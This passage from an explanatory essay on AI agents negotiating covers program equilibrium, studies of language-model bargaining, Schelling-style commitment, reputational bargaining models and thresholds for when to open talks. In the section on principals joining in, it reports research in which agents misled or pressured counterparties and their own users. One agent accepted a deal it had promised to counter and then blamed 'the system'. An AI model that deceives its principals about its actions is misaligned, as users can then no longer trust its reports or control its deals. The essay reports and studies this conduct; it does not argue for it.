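The rule breaks down if one programmer adds a single space. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposed a less fragile program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

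These methods require a counterpart to show its code, prove that it is running that code, and be unable to switch to different code afterwards. An unknown counterpart rarely meets these requirements. A negotiator has good reasons to keep its code private, since the code may contain the highest price it would pay. For an AI agent, the "code" includes billions of numerical weights and the principal's private instructions, and reading them doesn't reveal what the agent will do. Smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain, are an exception. Anyone can read them and, in simple cases, nobody can change them, so they can hold a payment until some condition is met. If the condition is that the coffee has arrived, somebody still has to report the delivery to the contract.

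### How well do AI agents bargain?

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to make deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on business-school negotiation cases and compared them with 167 sessions between trained students at an elite business school. One leading agent matched or beat the students.

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model. The agents could chat freely but made binding offers through a separate command, so nobody had to guess whether a price in a message was an offer. Each agent was told its own limit but not the other's.

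The most successful model opened with extreme offers and then conceded enough to reach a deal. It made the most deals and got the largest share of the gains. A cautious model conceded quickly, yet it made the fewest deals and got the smallest share as a buyer.

The researchers then trained two smaller models to negotiate. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reduced their share somewhat. The reward didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting, so the models learned to make deals. A counterpart's eagerness may come from training like this, so an AI shouldn't take it as evidence about how much the counterpart's principal wants the deal.

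*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found that warmth was associated with better results in a competition of over 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions people had written. MIT Sloan reports that aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but more often ended without a deal. This is compatible with Bergemann and colleagues' result, because an agent can open high, concede later and be friendly throughout. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with programs built specially for the game. The specially built programs gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although other players often rejected those proposals.

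The best field evidence comes from Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings. The employees carried out the deals from one market, but the company secretly ran three more with the same people and goods. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

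The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the midpoint, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. People who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on prices.

### Knowing whom to trust, and acting on it

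Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, added a hostile party. Five AI agents negotiated five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. A proposal passed if four agents accepted it. Each agent had a private minimum score below which it preferred no deal. Every game had at least one deal that satisfied all four honest agents.

The fifth agent was secretly trying to prevent agreement. Its minimum was higher than the 100 points it could get from the best possible deal, so it could never meet the second condition. The others couldn't see this, and its refusals looked like those of a tough but honest negotiator.

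The same agents played 20 games in a row, each lasting up to 15 rounds. After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted each other and carried the scores into the next game. By the fifth game, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But the scores alone didn't significantly raise the rate of agreement. The table shows the results for the model Grok 4.1 Fast, in groups with one hard bargainer and three honest agents that were more flexible. In these results, the agents that formed their own scores also chose the criteria.

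| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores, with no advice on using them | 45.0% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Advice and their own scores | 68.5% |

The agents needed both accurate scores and advice on how to use them. In a further test, Sarker and colleagues gave agents that had received the advice the scores that other agents had formed without it. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how those other agents had formed their scores, so most of the improvement came from using the scores better.

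Some deals failed because an honest agent held out for more. The saboteur's vote was already lost, so one more refusal was enough to block a proposal. One agent trusted the proposer but turned down a deal worth 77 points to it, hoping for one worth 92. Others assumed that a deal would fail once the saboteur opposed it, although the four honest agents could have passed it without that vote.

The advice didn't help every model. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash were often better at spotting the saboteur but gained less from it, and they gained nothing significant in groups with two hard bargainers. Frequent agreement isn't always a good sign, either. GPT-5.4 Mini, running without a reasoning step, reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of those agreements at least one party accepted less than its minimum.

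### When the principal joins in

An agent's principal may follow a negotiation instead of just giving instructions at the start. Pan and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In the first, the agent had a written description of what its user wanted. In the second, it had to ask the user what they wanted, could consult them during the talks, and needed their consent to the final deal. Another language model played the user.

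Agents with a user got 13.7% higher payouts on average. They made smaller concessions and held out longer, making 5.0 offers per game compared with 2.9. The gain was largest in games about a single price or sum of money. It disappeared in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can benefit by finding out what the other values most.

The agents also behaved worse. The share that misled or improperly pressured the other side, or brought in terms outside the negotiation, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of games, they misled or pressured their own user. One told its user that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. This behaviour didn't bring higher payouts.

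When the user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", the higher payouts vanished, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of games. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". An acceptance from such an agent doesn't show that its user has understood the terms. For a large order, the café's AI should send the final terms to someone at the supplier and wait for that person to confirm them.

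## Why would a counterpart hide that it can negotiate, or pretend that it can?

A supplier can often charge more if its customers believe that nobody there can change the price. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by being unable to hear, reconsider or give way. Other counterparts pretend to negotiate but don't intend to keep a deal, or have no power to keep one. An AI that believes either kind of counterpart can lose money.

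### The advantage of being unable to yield

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Before agreeing on a price, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001, so they would rather walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it. The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it, or can find the third party and pay them a little to cancel it.

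A machine can serve the same purpose as the bet. In 1957, striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks to stop trains. Schelling suggested that a driver could set the train to roll forward slowly and climb down from the cab in full view. The strikers would then have to move, because nobody would be in the cab to stop the train. They could prevent this by locking themselves to the track and throwing away the key, but only if they told the driver before he climbed down.

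A seller can use a pricing script for a much less dangerous version of this tactic. Suppose the poster shop's rival announces that its script will undercut any price down to £6, and that nobody will look at it until January. If the shop believes this, it has no reason to start a price war, because losses won't make the rival back down. But most owners can change their scripts whenever they like. An owner who checks the sales every evening can still back down, like a driver who has stayed in the cab, so the shop's AI should try to find out whether anyone is checking.

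A counterpart may also hide its ability to negotiate in order to protect itself. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't open the truck. Similarly, a shop's AI that says it can't change prices is safer from persistent customers, such as the journalists who persuaded the Wall Street Journal's AI shopkeeper to give away its stock. So a counterpart that falsely says it can't negotiate isn't necessarily greedy or hostile.

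### What is a reputation for obstinacy worth?

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models what a party gains if others merely suspect that it can't yield. Each side may be an obstinate type, and a flexible party can make the same demand as an obstinate one and hope that the other side can't tell the difference.

Suppose the café and its supplier can gain £300 between them, and each demands 60% of it, or £180. Whoever gives in gets the remaining £120. Each day of delay reduces a deal's value to each side by about 10%.

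A flexible café that waits another day loses about 0.1 × £120, or £12. If the supplier gives in, the café gains an extra £60. Waiting and giving in are equally good for the café if the supplier gives in at a rate of 12/60, or 0.2 a day. If the rate were higher, the café would always wait, and if it were lower, the café would give in immediately. In general, side i has to give in at the rate

λ<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>j</sub>(1 − α<sub>i</sub>) / (α<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub> − 1),

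where α<sub>i</sub> and α<sub>j</sub> are the shares the two sides demand and r<sub>j</sub> is the other side's rate of impatience, here 0.1.

Obstinate types never give in, so a side looks more obstinate the longer it holds out. If the café initially gives a 10% probability to the supplier being obstinate, this rises to 27% after five days and reaches 100% after 11.5. The time this takes is

T<sub>i</sub> = −ln(z<sub>i</sub>) / λ<sub>i</sub>,

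where z<sub>i</sub> is the initial probability that side i is obstinate. If the supplier gives only a 1% probability to the café being obstinate, the café would need 23 days to remove all doubt.

Abreu and Gul prove that both sides must remove all doubt at the same moment. Otherwise, a flexible café would be certain on day 11.5 that the supplier was obstinate, and would give in at once. A flexible supplier would anticipate this and stop giving in shortly before, so the café would no longer have a reason to wait that long. To avoid this, the café must give in at the start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't give in then, the probability that it is obstinate rises from 1% to 0.01/0.1, or 10%, equal to the supplier's.

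A flexible supplier therefore gains £174 on average (0.9 × £180 + 0.1 × £120). The table shows how this average changes with the supplier's reputation if the café's reputation stays at 1%.

| Initial probability that the supplier is obstinate | Chance that the café gives in at once | Flexible supplier's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | £120 |
| 2% | 50% | £150 |
| 5% | 80% | £168 |
| 10% | 90% | £174 |
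| 50% | 98% | £179 |

A counterpart doesn't need to pass convincingly as a machine, because it gets most of the benefit by looking slightly more like one than the other side does. A flexible café gets £120 in every row, so the supplier's extra money comes from avoiding a long standoff, which costs the two sides £60 between them in the first row.

Pretending to be obstinate helps the supplier less when it demands more. If it demands 80% instead of 60%, its rate of giving in falls to 0.05 a day and the café's to 0.1. Each side would now have to hold out for 46 days to remove all doubt that it is obstinate, so the café no longer gives in at the start. The supplier's average gain falls back to £120, even though the café still thinks the supplier is ten times as likely to be obstinate as the supplier thinks the café is.

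In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory by introducing obstinate types into bargaining games. Participants imitated these types, but they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts, so pretending to be obstinate may waste more in practice than the calculation suggests.

### Where strangers differ from the model

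Abreu and Gul assume that both sides know each other's impatience and agree on how likely each is to be obstinate. Two AIs that have just met may not agree. Suppose each thinks it has the 10% reputation and the other has the 1% reputation. Each then expects a 90% chance that the other will give in at once. Neither does, and they start a standoff that could last eleven days.

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types are also very simple. They note that the result may fail if an obstinate party demands one share but will accept 80% of it. Many pricing tools similarly advertise one price but have a lower minimum. An AI that faces a fixed demand should therefore offer slightly less before accepting it.

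The model doesn't explain why obstinate types exist. Abreu and Sethi try to explain this in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*. They assume that flexible behaviour carries a penalty because it is more sophisticated. Even if the penalty is tiny, a stable population has to include some obstinate players. The assumption fits software well, since a fixed rule costs almost nothing to run, while a language model costs money with every message.

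Finally, neither side in the model can inspect the other. If the café could inspect the supplier's system, and both sides knew the result, a supplier found to be flexible would give in at once, because the café might still be obstinate. The café would get £180 from a flexible supplier and £120 from an obstinate one, or £174 on average, so the inspection would be worth up to £54 to it. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) adds something closer to an inspection by letting the parties issue ultimatums, where what each gets if they disagree depends on the other's true type.

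### What if anyone can install an obstinate program?

A supplier can actually be obstinate, rather than pretend to be, by installing a script that demands 60% and ignoring all replies. Other suppliers can copy the script at almost no cost.

Suppose businesses meet in pairs to divide £300. Two flexible businesses split it equally, a flexible one accepts whatever a script leaves it, and two scripts fail to make a deal. If a share x of businesses use scripts that demand 60%, a script and a flexible business do equally well when

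180(1 − x) = 150(1 − x) + 120x,

which gives x = 20%. Below that, more businesses gain by installing a script. At that point 4% of meetings fail, and everyone averages £144 rather than the £150 they would get if nobody used a script. With scripts that demand 80%, the balance comes at x = 60%. Then 36% of meetings fail and the average gain is only £96.

These scripts make money only because flexible businesses accept their terms. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) found that if the size of the gain is certain, evolution favours parties that insist on at least half, and everyone ends up splitting the gain equally. A greedy script gets nothing from such parties. But when conditions are uncertain enough, flexible behaviour reappears, and the 1995 version of the paper adds that "flexibility attracts greediness", so some negotiations fail.

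An AI could adopt a policy of never rewarding a counterpart for deliberately making itself obstinate. Schelling gives the example of an old English law that made it a serious crime to pay off pirates on the coast. The law may look cruel to the victims, but pirates have less reason to threaten people who can't pay.

The policy is expensive against true devices, which are scripts whose owners would have set the same terms whatever the AI's policy was. Refusing one costs the café £120 and deters nobody. The table compares four policies towards scripts that demand 60%. It assumes that strategic suppliers know the café's policy in advance, and split the gain equally if using a script wouldn't earn them more.

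| Café's policy | Gain from a true device | Gain from a strategic supplier | Average if half are true devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every script's terms | £120 | £120 | £120 |
| Refuse every script's terms | £0 | £150 | £75 |
| Refuse at random, slightly more than one time in six | £100 | £150 | £125 |
| Refuse only apparent strategic scripts, with 10% of each kind misjudged | £108 | £150 | £129 |

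Random refusal works because a script that gets £180 five times out of six averages £150, no more than it would get from an equal split. The café does better by refusing slightly more than one script in six if fewer than about 60% of the scripts are true devices. Refusing every script is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% are.

The policy deters suppliers only if they hear about it before they install their scripts. Schelling likewise says that the time to show disbelief in a threat is before the other side has committed itself. A single café that refuses a stranger's script will probably just lose £120. But if thousands of businesses use the same AI model to negotiate, suppliers who have never dealt with any of those businesses could learn of its policy.

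### Pretending to be able to make a deal

A counterpart that doesn't intend to make a deal may still gain from discussing one. Schelling asked whether negotiators face a penalty for withdrawing an offer after the other side accepts it, or for hiring an agent to make insincere offers that test the other side's position. Without a penalty, a counterpart can use fake offers to find out how much the other side would concede.

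Suppose a supplier's AI has a secret minimum price between £600 and £900, and accepts anything above it. A fake buyer offers £750. If the AI accepts, the buyer withdraws and tries £675, and if it refuses, the buyer tries £825. Each offer halves the range, so five offers narrow it from £300 to less than £10. The supplier can prevent most of this by making accepted offers binding, because the first acceptance then ends the search with a sale.

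Other counterparts talk to gain time. A competitor might keep the café talking until the wholesaler's £900 offer expires, leaving the café with a worse disagreement point. An attacker might discuss terms with the AI that guards a network while copying its files. An AI can protect itself by carrying on with its alternative during the talks. The café could decide to order from the wholesaler on Friday unless it has a signed deal by then, and the network's AI could keep disconnecting infected machines while it talks.

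A counterpart may also take payment for something it can't provide, as when somebody demands a ransom but can't unlock the files. The agent that negotiates may not know that its side can't deliver. For example, a sales agent trained to be agreeable can promise a Friday delivery in good faith when its owner has no way to make it.

### The secret handshake

AIs that want to cooperate could try to recognise each other by a signal, such as an unusual word in a greeting. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake. Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) describes how one could spread.

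Suppose many crawlers meet at random in pairs at the archive, with the same results as before: 3,000 pages each if both go gently, 1,000 each if both go hard, and 5,000 for one that goes hard alone. At first, all of them go hard. Then a company releases crawlers that add an odd word to their requests. They go gently with any crawler that sends the same word, and hard with the rest. If they make up a share s of all crawlers, they average, in thousands of pages,

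3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s,

while the others still get 1. The newcomers risk nothing when they meet the old crawlers and do better when they meet each other, so other companies have a reason to copy them.

But a company can also build a crawler that sends the word and doesn't cooperate. When there are only a few of these mimics, and they always go hard, they average 5s + 1(1 − s), or 1 + 4s, where s is the share of crawlers that are honest senders. If that share is a tenth, mimics average 1.4 and honest senders average 1.2. Once mimics outnumber honest senders by more than two to one, an honest crawler would do better not to send the word.

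Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that after mimics ruin one handshake, a group with a different handshake can start cooperating again, so the population alternates between cooperation and defection. As new strategies become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. It is generally more common when cooperating brings large benefits and cheating adds little.

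Handshakes are safer when the parties want the same thing. If two AIs would both benefit from switching to a faster data format, neither gains by sending the signal and then using the slow one. Robson found that a handshake can permanently replace a poor convention with a better one in such cases, but brings only temporary cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar contrast for costly signals. Coordination became almost complete in a stag hunt, a game in which each party does best to cooperate if its partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived, but cheats continued to exploit cooperators.

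Past behaviour is harder to copy than a word. In Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), each player sees a few of its partner's past actions towards others. Players who respond to those actions can sustain cooperation even when handshakes are available, because a handshake that slightly lowers a player's payoff no longer gains enough to make up for the loss. An AI can ask for a record of completed deals, but it should check who the other parties were, because a fraudster could create a hundred accounts and have them trade honestly with each other.

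### Which tests resist disguise?

A test is hard to fake if a pretender would lose more by taking it than an honest party would. Hurd's *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games* (1995) shows that reliable communication can be stable even when honest parties lose nothing by signaling, because it can be enough that a liar would lose something by lying.

The poster shop's AI can use this to test whether its rival is really following a fixed rule. Suppose both shops have gone back to about £9.50, and the AI lists a single poster at £6.50. A script that always undercuts by a penny will cut the price of the rival's whole stock to £6.49. A person imitating the script would have to do the same and lose £3 on every poster sold, while the test costs the AI's shop about £3 in total. If the rival stays at £9.49 and lets the cheap poster sell, it isn't following the simple rule. The owner may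 have stepped in, or a better script may ignore sellers with only one copy.

An offer can work in the same way. If the supplier says its price is fixed at £780 a month, the café could offer £770 a month for a year. A script that can't read the offer will ignore it. A flexible supplier whose costs stay the same would gain £170 a month from the contract, so keeping up the pretence could cost it £2,040 over the year. It might still refuse if other customers would find out that its prices are negotiable. Schelling observed that a commitment based on reputation needs an audience, so the café should make the offer privately. He also recommended giving an opponent an excuse to concede. If the café calls the lower price a discount for a long contract, the supplier can accept without admitting that its fixed price was a bluff.

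These tests won't expose a supplier that has truly locked itself into a script, because it isn't pretending. The café then has to look for someone who can still override the script, or apply its policy on obstinate scripts.

A counterpart that claims it can carry out a deal should have to carry out a small part of it first. This exposes a supplier with no beans, but not one that plans to deliver small orders and then disappear with a large payment. Such a supplier loses nothing by building a good record, because it profits from the small orders too. The café should therefore vary the size of its orders without warning and limit how much it pays in advance.

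If the café pays £750 a month in advance, a dishonest supplier can keep the money and sell the beans to the restaurant for another £600. Cheating loses it £150 for each further month of business, so it has a reason to stay honest only if it expects more than four further months. If the café pays weekly instead, the supplier gains £150 by cheating and loses £37.50 for each further week of business, so it has a reason to deliver as long as it expects more than four further weeks. Weekly payments also reduce the most the café can lose at once from £750 to £187.50.

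## How sure should an AI be before it negotiates?

How sure an AI should be before it negotiates depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The café's AI finds a chat window on the website of a coffee importer it has never dealt with, and can't tell whether whatever answers can bargain. It will never negotiate with a stranger if it waits until it is certain, but trying to negotiate with everything would take up most of its time in haggling with scripts.

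### The threshold

Treating a counterpart that can't bargain as one that can is a false alarm, and the opposite mistake is a miss. Let p be the probability that the counterpart can bargain, G the gain from talking if it can, and L the loss from talking if it can't. Opening talks reduces the payoff by c in both cases. All amounts are relative to walking away, which counts as zero.

| | Counterpart can bargain | Counterpart can't bargain |
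|---|---|---|
| AI talks | G − c | −L − c (false alarm) |
| AI walks away | 0 (miss) | 0 |

If the two sides are in conflict, G includes the damage that a settlement would prevent, so a miss can be very harmful even though its value in the table is zero.

Talking gains pG − (1 − p)L − c on average, which is positive if

p > (L + c) / (G + L).

Suppose a deal with the importer would save the café £100, a pointless conversation would waste £10, and opening talks costs £1. The threshold is 11/110, or 0.10, so the AI should open talks if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the importer's system can bargain, even if it is fairly sure the talks will fail.

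Now suppose that talking exposes the café to exploitation, because the AI has to share the café's purchase records and a system that only collects such records would cost the café £300. The threshold rises to 301/400, or about 0.75.

### What is a test worth?

If p is only 0.05, talking on the first set of costs loses £5.50 on average:

(0.05 × 100) − (0.95 × 10) − 1 = −5.5.

The AI should walk away unless it can learn more. Suppose it can run a probe for £1, such as an offer with different prices for different delivery dates. Counterparts that can bargain pass this test 90% of the time, and the others pass 10% of the time. The AI talks only to those that pass. In 1,000 such encounters:

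- 50 counterparts can bargain and 45 of them pass, which gains 45 × £99, or £4,455.
- 950 can't bargain but 95 of them pass, which loses 95 × £11, or £1,045.
- The tests cost £1,000.

That leaves £2,410, or about £2.40 per encounter, compared with nothing for walking away. Only 32% of the counterparts that pass can bargain, but this is well above the 10% threshold.

The same test isn't worth running on everyone. The table shows when to use it.

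| What the AI should do | If a false alarm loses £10 | If a false alarm loses £300 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away without testing | p below 2% | p below 26% |
| Test, and talk only after a pass | p from 2% to 45% | p from 26% to 96% |
| Talk without testing | p above 45% | p above 96% |

Outside the middle row, the test result wouldn't change the AI's choice, or would change it too rarely to justify spending £1. When false alarms are expensive, the AI should test even a counterpart that can very probably bargain.

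These figures assume that nobody is trying to beat the test. Somebody who profits from getting the AI to talk can rewrite their scripts to pass. At p = 0.05, the test brings in £1.37 per encounter when 20% of scripts pass, and it is worth less than £1 once more than about a third do. The scripts that pass may also be more harmful than the rest, because somebody worked to disguise them. Even if only 10% of scripts pass, the gain disappears once the average loss from talking to one of them reaches about £35. Counterparts that fail on purpose to hide their ability to bargain also lower the test's value.

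The AI can watch for this by recording what share of counterparts pass the test and how many deals it makes. With the original figures, 14% pass. If that share climbs to 35% and the number of deals stays the same, somebody has probably learned how to pass the test, and the AI should change it.

### Do people lean towards the cheaper mistake?

Engineers make fire alarms oversensitive because a missed fire does more harm than a false alarm. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that evolution has similarly biased human judgement towards whichever mistake was less harmful to people's ancestors, even if this makes mistakes more frequent overall.

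Too much doubt can also be the less harmful mistake. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship, because wrongly trusting a man would have harmed an ancestral woman more than wrongly doubting him. They asked 217 students to rate how far men avoid commitment, on a seven-point scale. Women's ratings averaged 4.52 and men's averaged 3.96. This fits the prediction, but the study did not directly measure men's intentions, so the men may have been the ones who were wrong.

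McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, work out how strongly someone must believe in a possibility before acting on it. If people always choose the option with the better expected result, the minimum belief is 1/(1 + z), where z is the loss from wrongly holding back divided by the loss from wrongly acting. In the café's first case, a miss gives up £99 and a false alarm costs £11, so z is 9 and the minimum is again 0.10. If the two losses were equal, the minimum would be 0.50, and if z were 99, it would be 0.01, so most of the drop comes from modest differences between the losses.

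McKay and Efferson also point out that people can avoid a serious mistake without believing anything false. In their example, George Clooney knows that only 2% of women would welcome his advances, but approaches every woman he meets because he would much rather be slapped than miss an opportunity. An AI should likewise base its estimate of p only on the evidence, and account for the consequences of mistakes when it sets the threshold. If it also raises p to be safe, it counts those consequences twice. It may then use the inflated estimate to decide whether to pay in advance, when the worse mistake is to trust the counterpart wrongly.

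### Do people see agents that aren't there?

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film they had made, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, such as two men fighting over a woman. Even the student who described the film in geometrical terms called the large triangle "he" near the end. Heider and Simmel also used some of the same language as the students, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated.

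Guthrie (1993), in *Faces in the Clouds*, explained such habits by comparing the harm that different mistakes do. Mistaking a boulder for a bear does a hiker little harm, while the opposite mistake may do a great deal. He thought people therefore find living and humanlike things everywhere, and that religion grew out of this. Barrett (2007), in *Cognitive Science of Religion*, retells the argument using the example of a rustle in the brush that may be the wind or a tiger. He calls the mental system responsible the hypersensitive agency detection device.

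Some indirect evidence fits this idea. The review *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) cites studies in which people reported faces in 30–40% of pictures that contained only random noise. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People more often took their partner for a human rather than a computer after an unusually unfavourable offer than after an unusually favourable one. A negotiator should resist this inference, because anyone can set a script to make harsh offers.

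Direct tests have mostly failed to find the predicted effect. If people over-detect agents to avoid danger, they should do it more when they feel threatened. Maij and colleagues tried to frighten 233 people in six experiments, using unpleasant pictures, horror-film music or a dark basement in virtual reality. The participants then tried to detect a walking figure among moving dots or a person in noisy sound, or judged whether shapes were moving on purpose. The threats didn't increase false detections. In the experiments on detecting people, participants generally leaned towards answering that nobody was there. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* reports seven more experiments, two of them on agent detection, in which making people feel less in control had no effect.

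One weakness of Maij and colleagues' experiments is that the threats had nothing to do with the agents. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) corrected this in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*. They sent 199 people through a foggy virtual forest and asked them to press a button whenever they noticed a being, though the forest contained none. Some participants had heard that the beings were hostile and others had heard a neutral description, but both groups expected the same number of beings. Those who had heard the beings were hostile averaged 4.9 presses and the others 3.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More anxious participants also pressed more often. The study therefore doesn't confirm that threat makes people detect more agents, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

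*Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) concludes that nearly 30 years of research have produced no evidence for a hypersensitive detection device. This is a little too strong, since two earlier studies found that threat increased detection, although the threats in those studies were also unrelated to the agents. The paper is more convincing about Heider and Simmel's film. The researchers designed the shapes to move like agents, so viewers who told a story about them weren't over-detecting agents.

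Willard and Russell-Wilks suggest that people attribute minds to things through deliberate effort, when something important happens and they can't find a simpler cause. Similarly, an AI that can't work out the rule behind a rival's pricing script may invent a motive for the prices.

Expectations have a clearer effect than threats. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed moving dots to 74 people and asked whether the dots formed a walking person. They told some participants that 75% of the displays contained a walker and others that 25% did, when the true figure was 50%. The group that expected more walkers answered "yes" more readily, especially when the display was noisiest. But overall, noise made participants more likely to answer "no", whereas a "better safe than sorry" bias would have made them more likely to answer "yes".

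### What if there are a million boulders?

The threshold formula concerns what a negotiator should do, so it doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute about what evolution has built into people. By the same formula, a hiker's rule may be wrong for an AI. If a bear attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless fright, the hiker should react to anything with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being a bear. The café's AI usually loses only a £100 deal when it misses a counterpart, and it may meet far more scripts than a hiker meets boulders. Talking to a million scripts would cost it £11 million. *The Embodied Hijack* makes the related point that people's readiness to see agents was reliable under conditions that artificial systems now strain.

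The base rate, the share of counterparts in a given place that can bargain, therefore matters as much as the costs. In an extreme case, Reworr and Volkov's honeypots, only about one hacking attempt in a million looked like the work of an AI agent. If only one counterpart in a million can bargain, a deal would have to be worth about £11 million to justify opening talks with a typical one. Passing the test described above would raise p to only nine in a million. The AI could demand six passes in a row, which a script would manage by luck one time in a million if the tests are independent. But for a £100 deal, each test would have to cost less than four thousandths of a penny.

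In Anthropic's staff market, by contrast, every counterpart was there to trade, so an agent would have wasted time by testing them. An AI should start with the base rate for the place where it meets the counterpart and update it as it meets more of them. A base rate for the whole internet would make it too suspicious in a market like Anthropic's and too trusting among hackers.

The base rate of agents among counterparts can also change in response to the AI's policy. If an AI is known to talk to anything, people who profit from wasting its time or collecting its data will send it more scripts.

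### Making the first move cheaper

The AI can often reduce L before it decides. For example, it can ask one plain question that reveals nothing, and leave if the reply makes no sense. If the question costs 5 pence and only a counterpart that can bargain would answer sensibly, asking is worthwhile when p is above about one in 2,000. This works only for moves the AI can undo. It can put a ten-minute limit on an offer, but it can't take back the highest price it would pay once it has revealed it.

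Small stakes help for a different reason. If the AI shrinks the £100 gain and the £300 loss to a tenth of their size, the threshold hardly moves, and even rises slightly to 31/40, or 78%, because opening talks still costs £1. The benefit comes from what the AI learns. Suppose it follows a successful small deal with a full-sized one, and stops if the small one goes wrong. Then

- a good counterpart brings in £10 + £100 − £2, or £108
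- a bad one costs £30 + £1, or £31.

If the AI starts with the small deal, it should go ahead when p is above 31/139, or 22%, compared with 75% for starting with the full deal. At p = 0.5, it gains £38.50 on average, but that becomes a loss if more than about 30% of the bad counterparts behave well in the small deal and then cheat in the large one.

The AI also needs to know when to give up. Suppose each message costs £1, a counterpart that can bargain answers any given message half the time, and a script never answers. An answer would lead to a deal worth £100. The next message is worth sending if

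p × 0.5 × 100 > 1,

which means that p has to be above 2%. If the AI starts at 20%, each silence lowers p, first to 11%, then to 6%, 3% and 1.5%. It should send four messages and stop. The £4 it has already spent is gone whatever it does, so it shouldn't count as a reason to send a fifth.

A script designed to waste time could answer just often enough to keep p above 2%, so the AI should also limit the total it will spend on any one counterpart before it has a firm offer.

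### What if nobody knows the numbers?

All these calculations need values for p and L, and the AI may have neither in a new kind of encounter. It has no record of similar counterparts from which to estimate p, and it can't be sure of L because it can't list everything that might go wrong. A threshold calculated from guesses could then look more precise than it is.

But the AI doesn't need exact numbers to know whether p is above the threshold. If p is somewhere between 15% and 40% and the threshold is 10%, it should talk. It can also calculate how large L can be before talking stops being worthwhile. At p = 0.4, with the usual gain of £100, that limit is £65, so the AI only has to judge whether it could lose more than that. Capping L is usually easier than estimating it, and the principal can often keep L below the limit, for instance by giving the AI that negotiates a small budget and no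 access to customer records.

If the range of p includes the threshold, the AI needs another rule. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case would stop it from ever talking to a stranger, because talking can always lose something and walking away counts as zero. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. In the café's first case, the maximum regret is £99 for walking away and £11 for talking, so the AI should talk. If a false alarm loses £300, it should walk away. This rule is more sensible for a single encounter, but it gives the same answer as assuming that p is one half, so with the first case's stakes the AI would talk to every one of a million scripts.

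A less extreme rule uses the lowest plausible p and the highest plausible L. If p may be as low as 15% and L as high as £50, talking loses £28.50 on average in the worst case, and the AI should decline. If its principal caps L at £10, talking gains £5.50 even at the lowest p, so the AI can go ahead.

The AI can also refer the decision to a human, and it can decide whether to do so with the same calculation it uses for any other test. Suppose a person's time costs £5 and their judgement is always right. In the café's first case, where p is 0.05, they would find a £99 deal one time in twenty. Asking is therefore worth £4.95 on average, which is less than it costs, so the AI shouldn't ask. If p is 0.5 and a false alarm loses £300, asking is worth £49.50, so the AI should ask.

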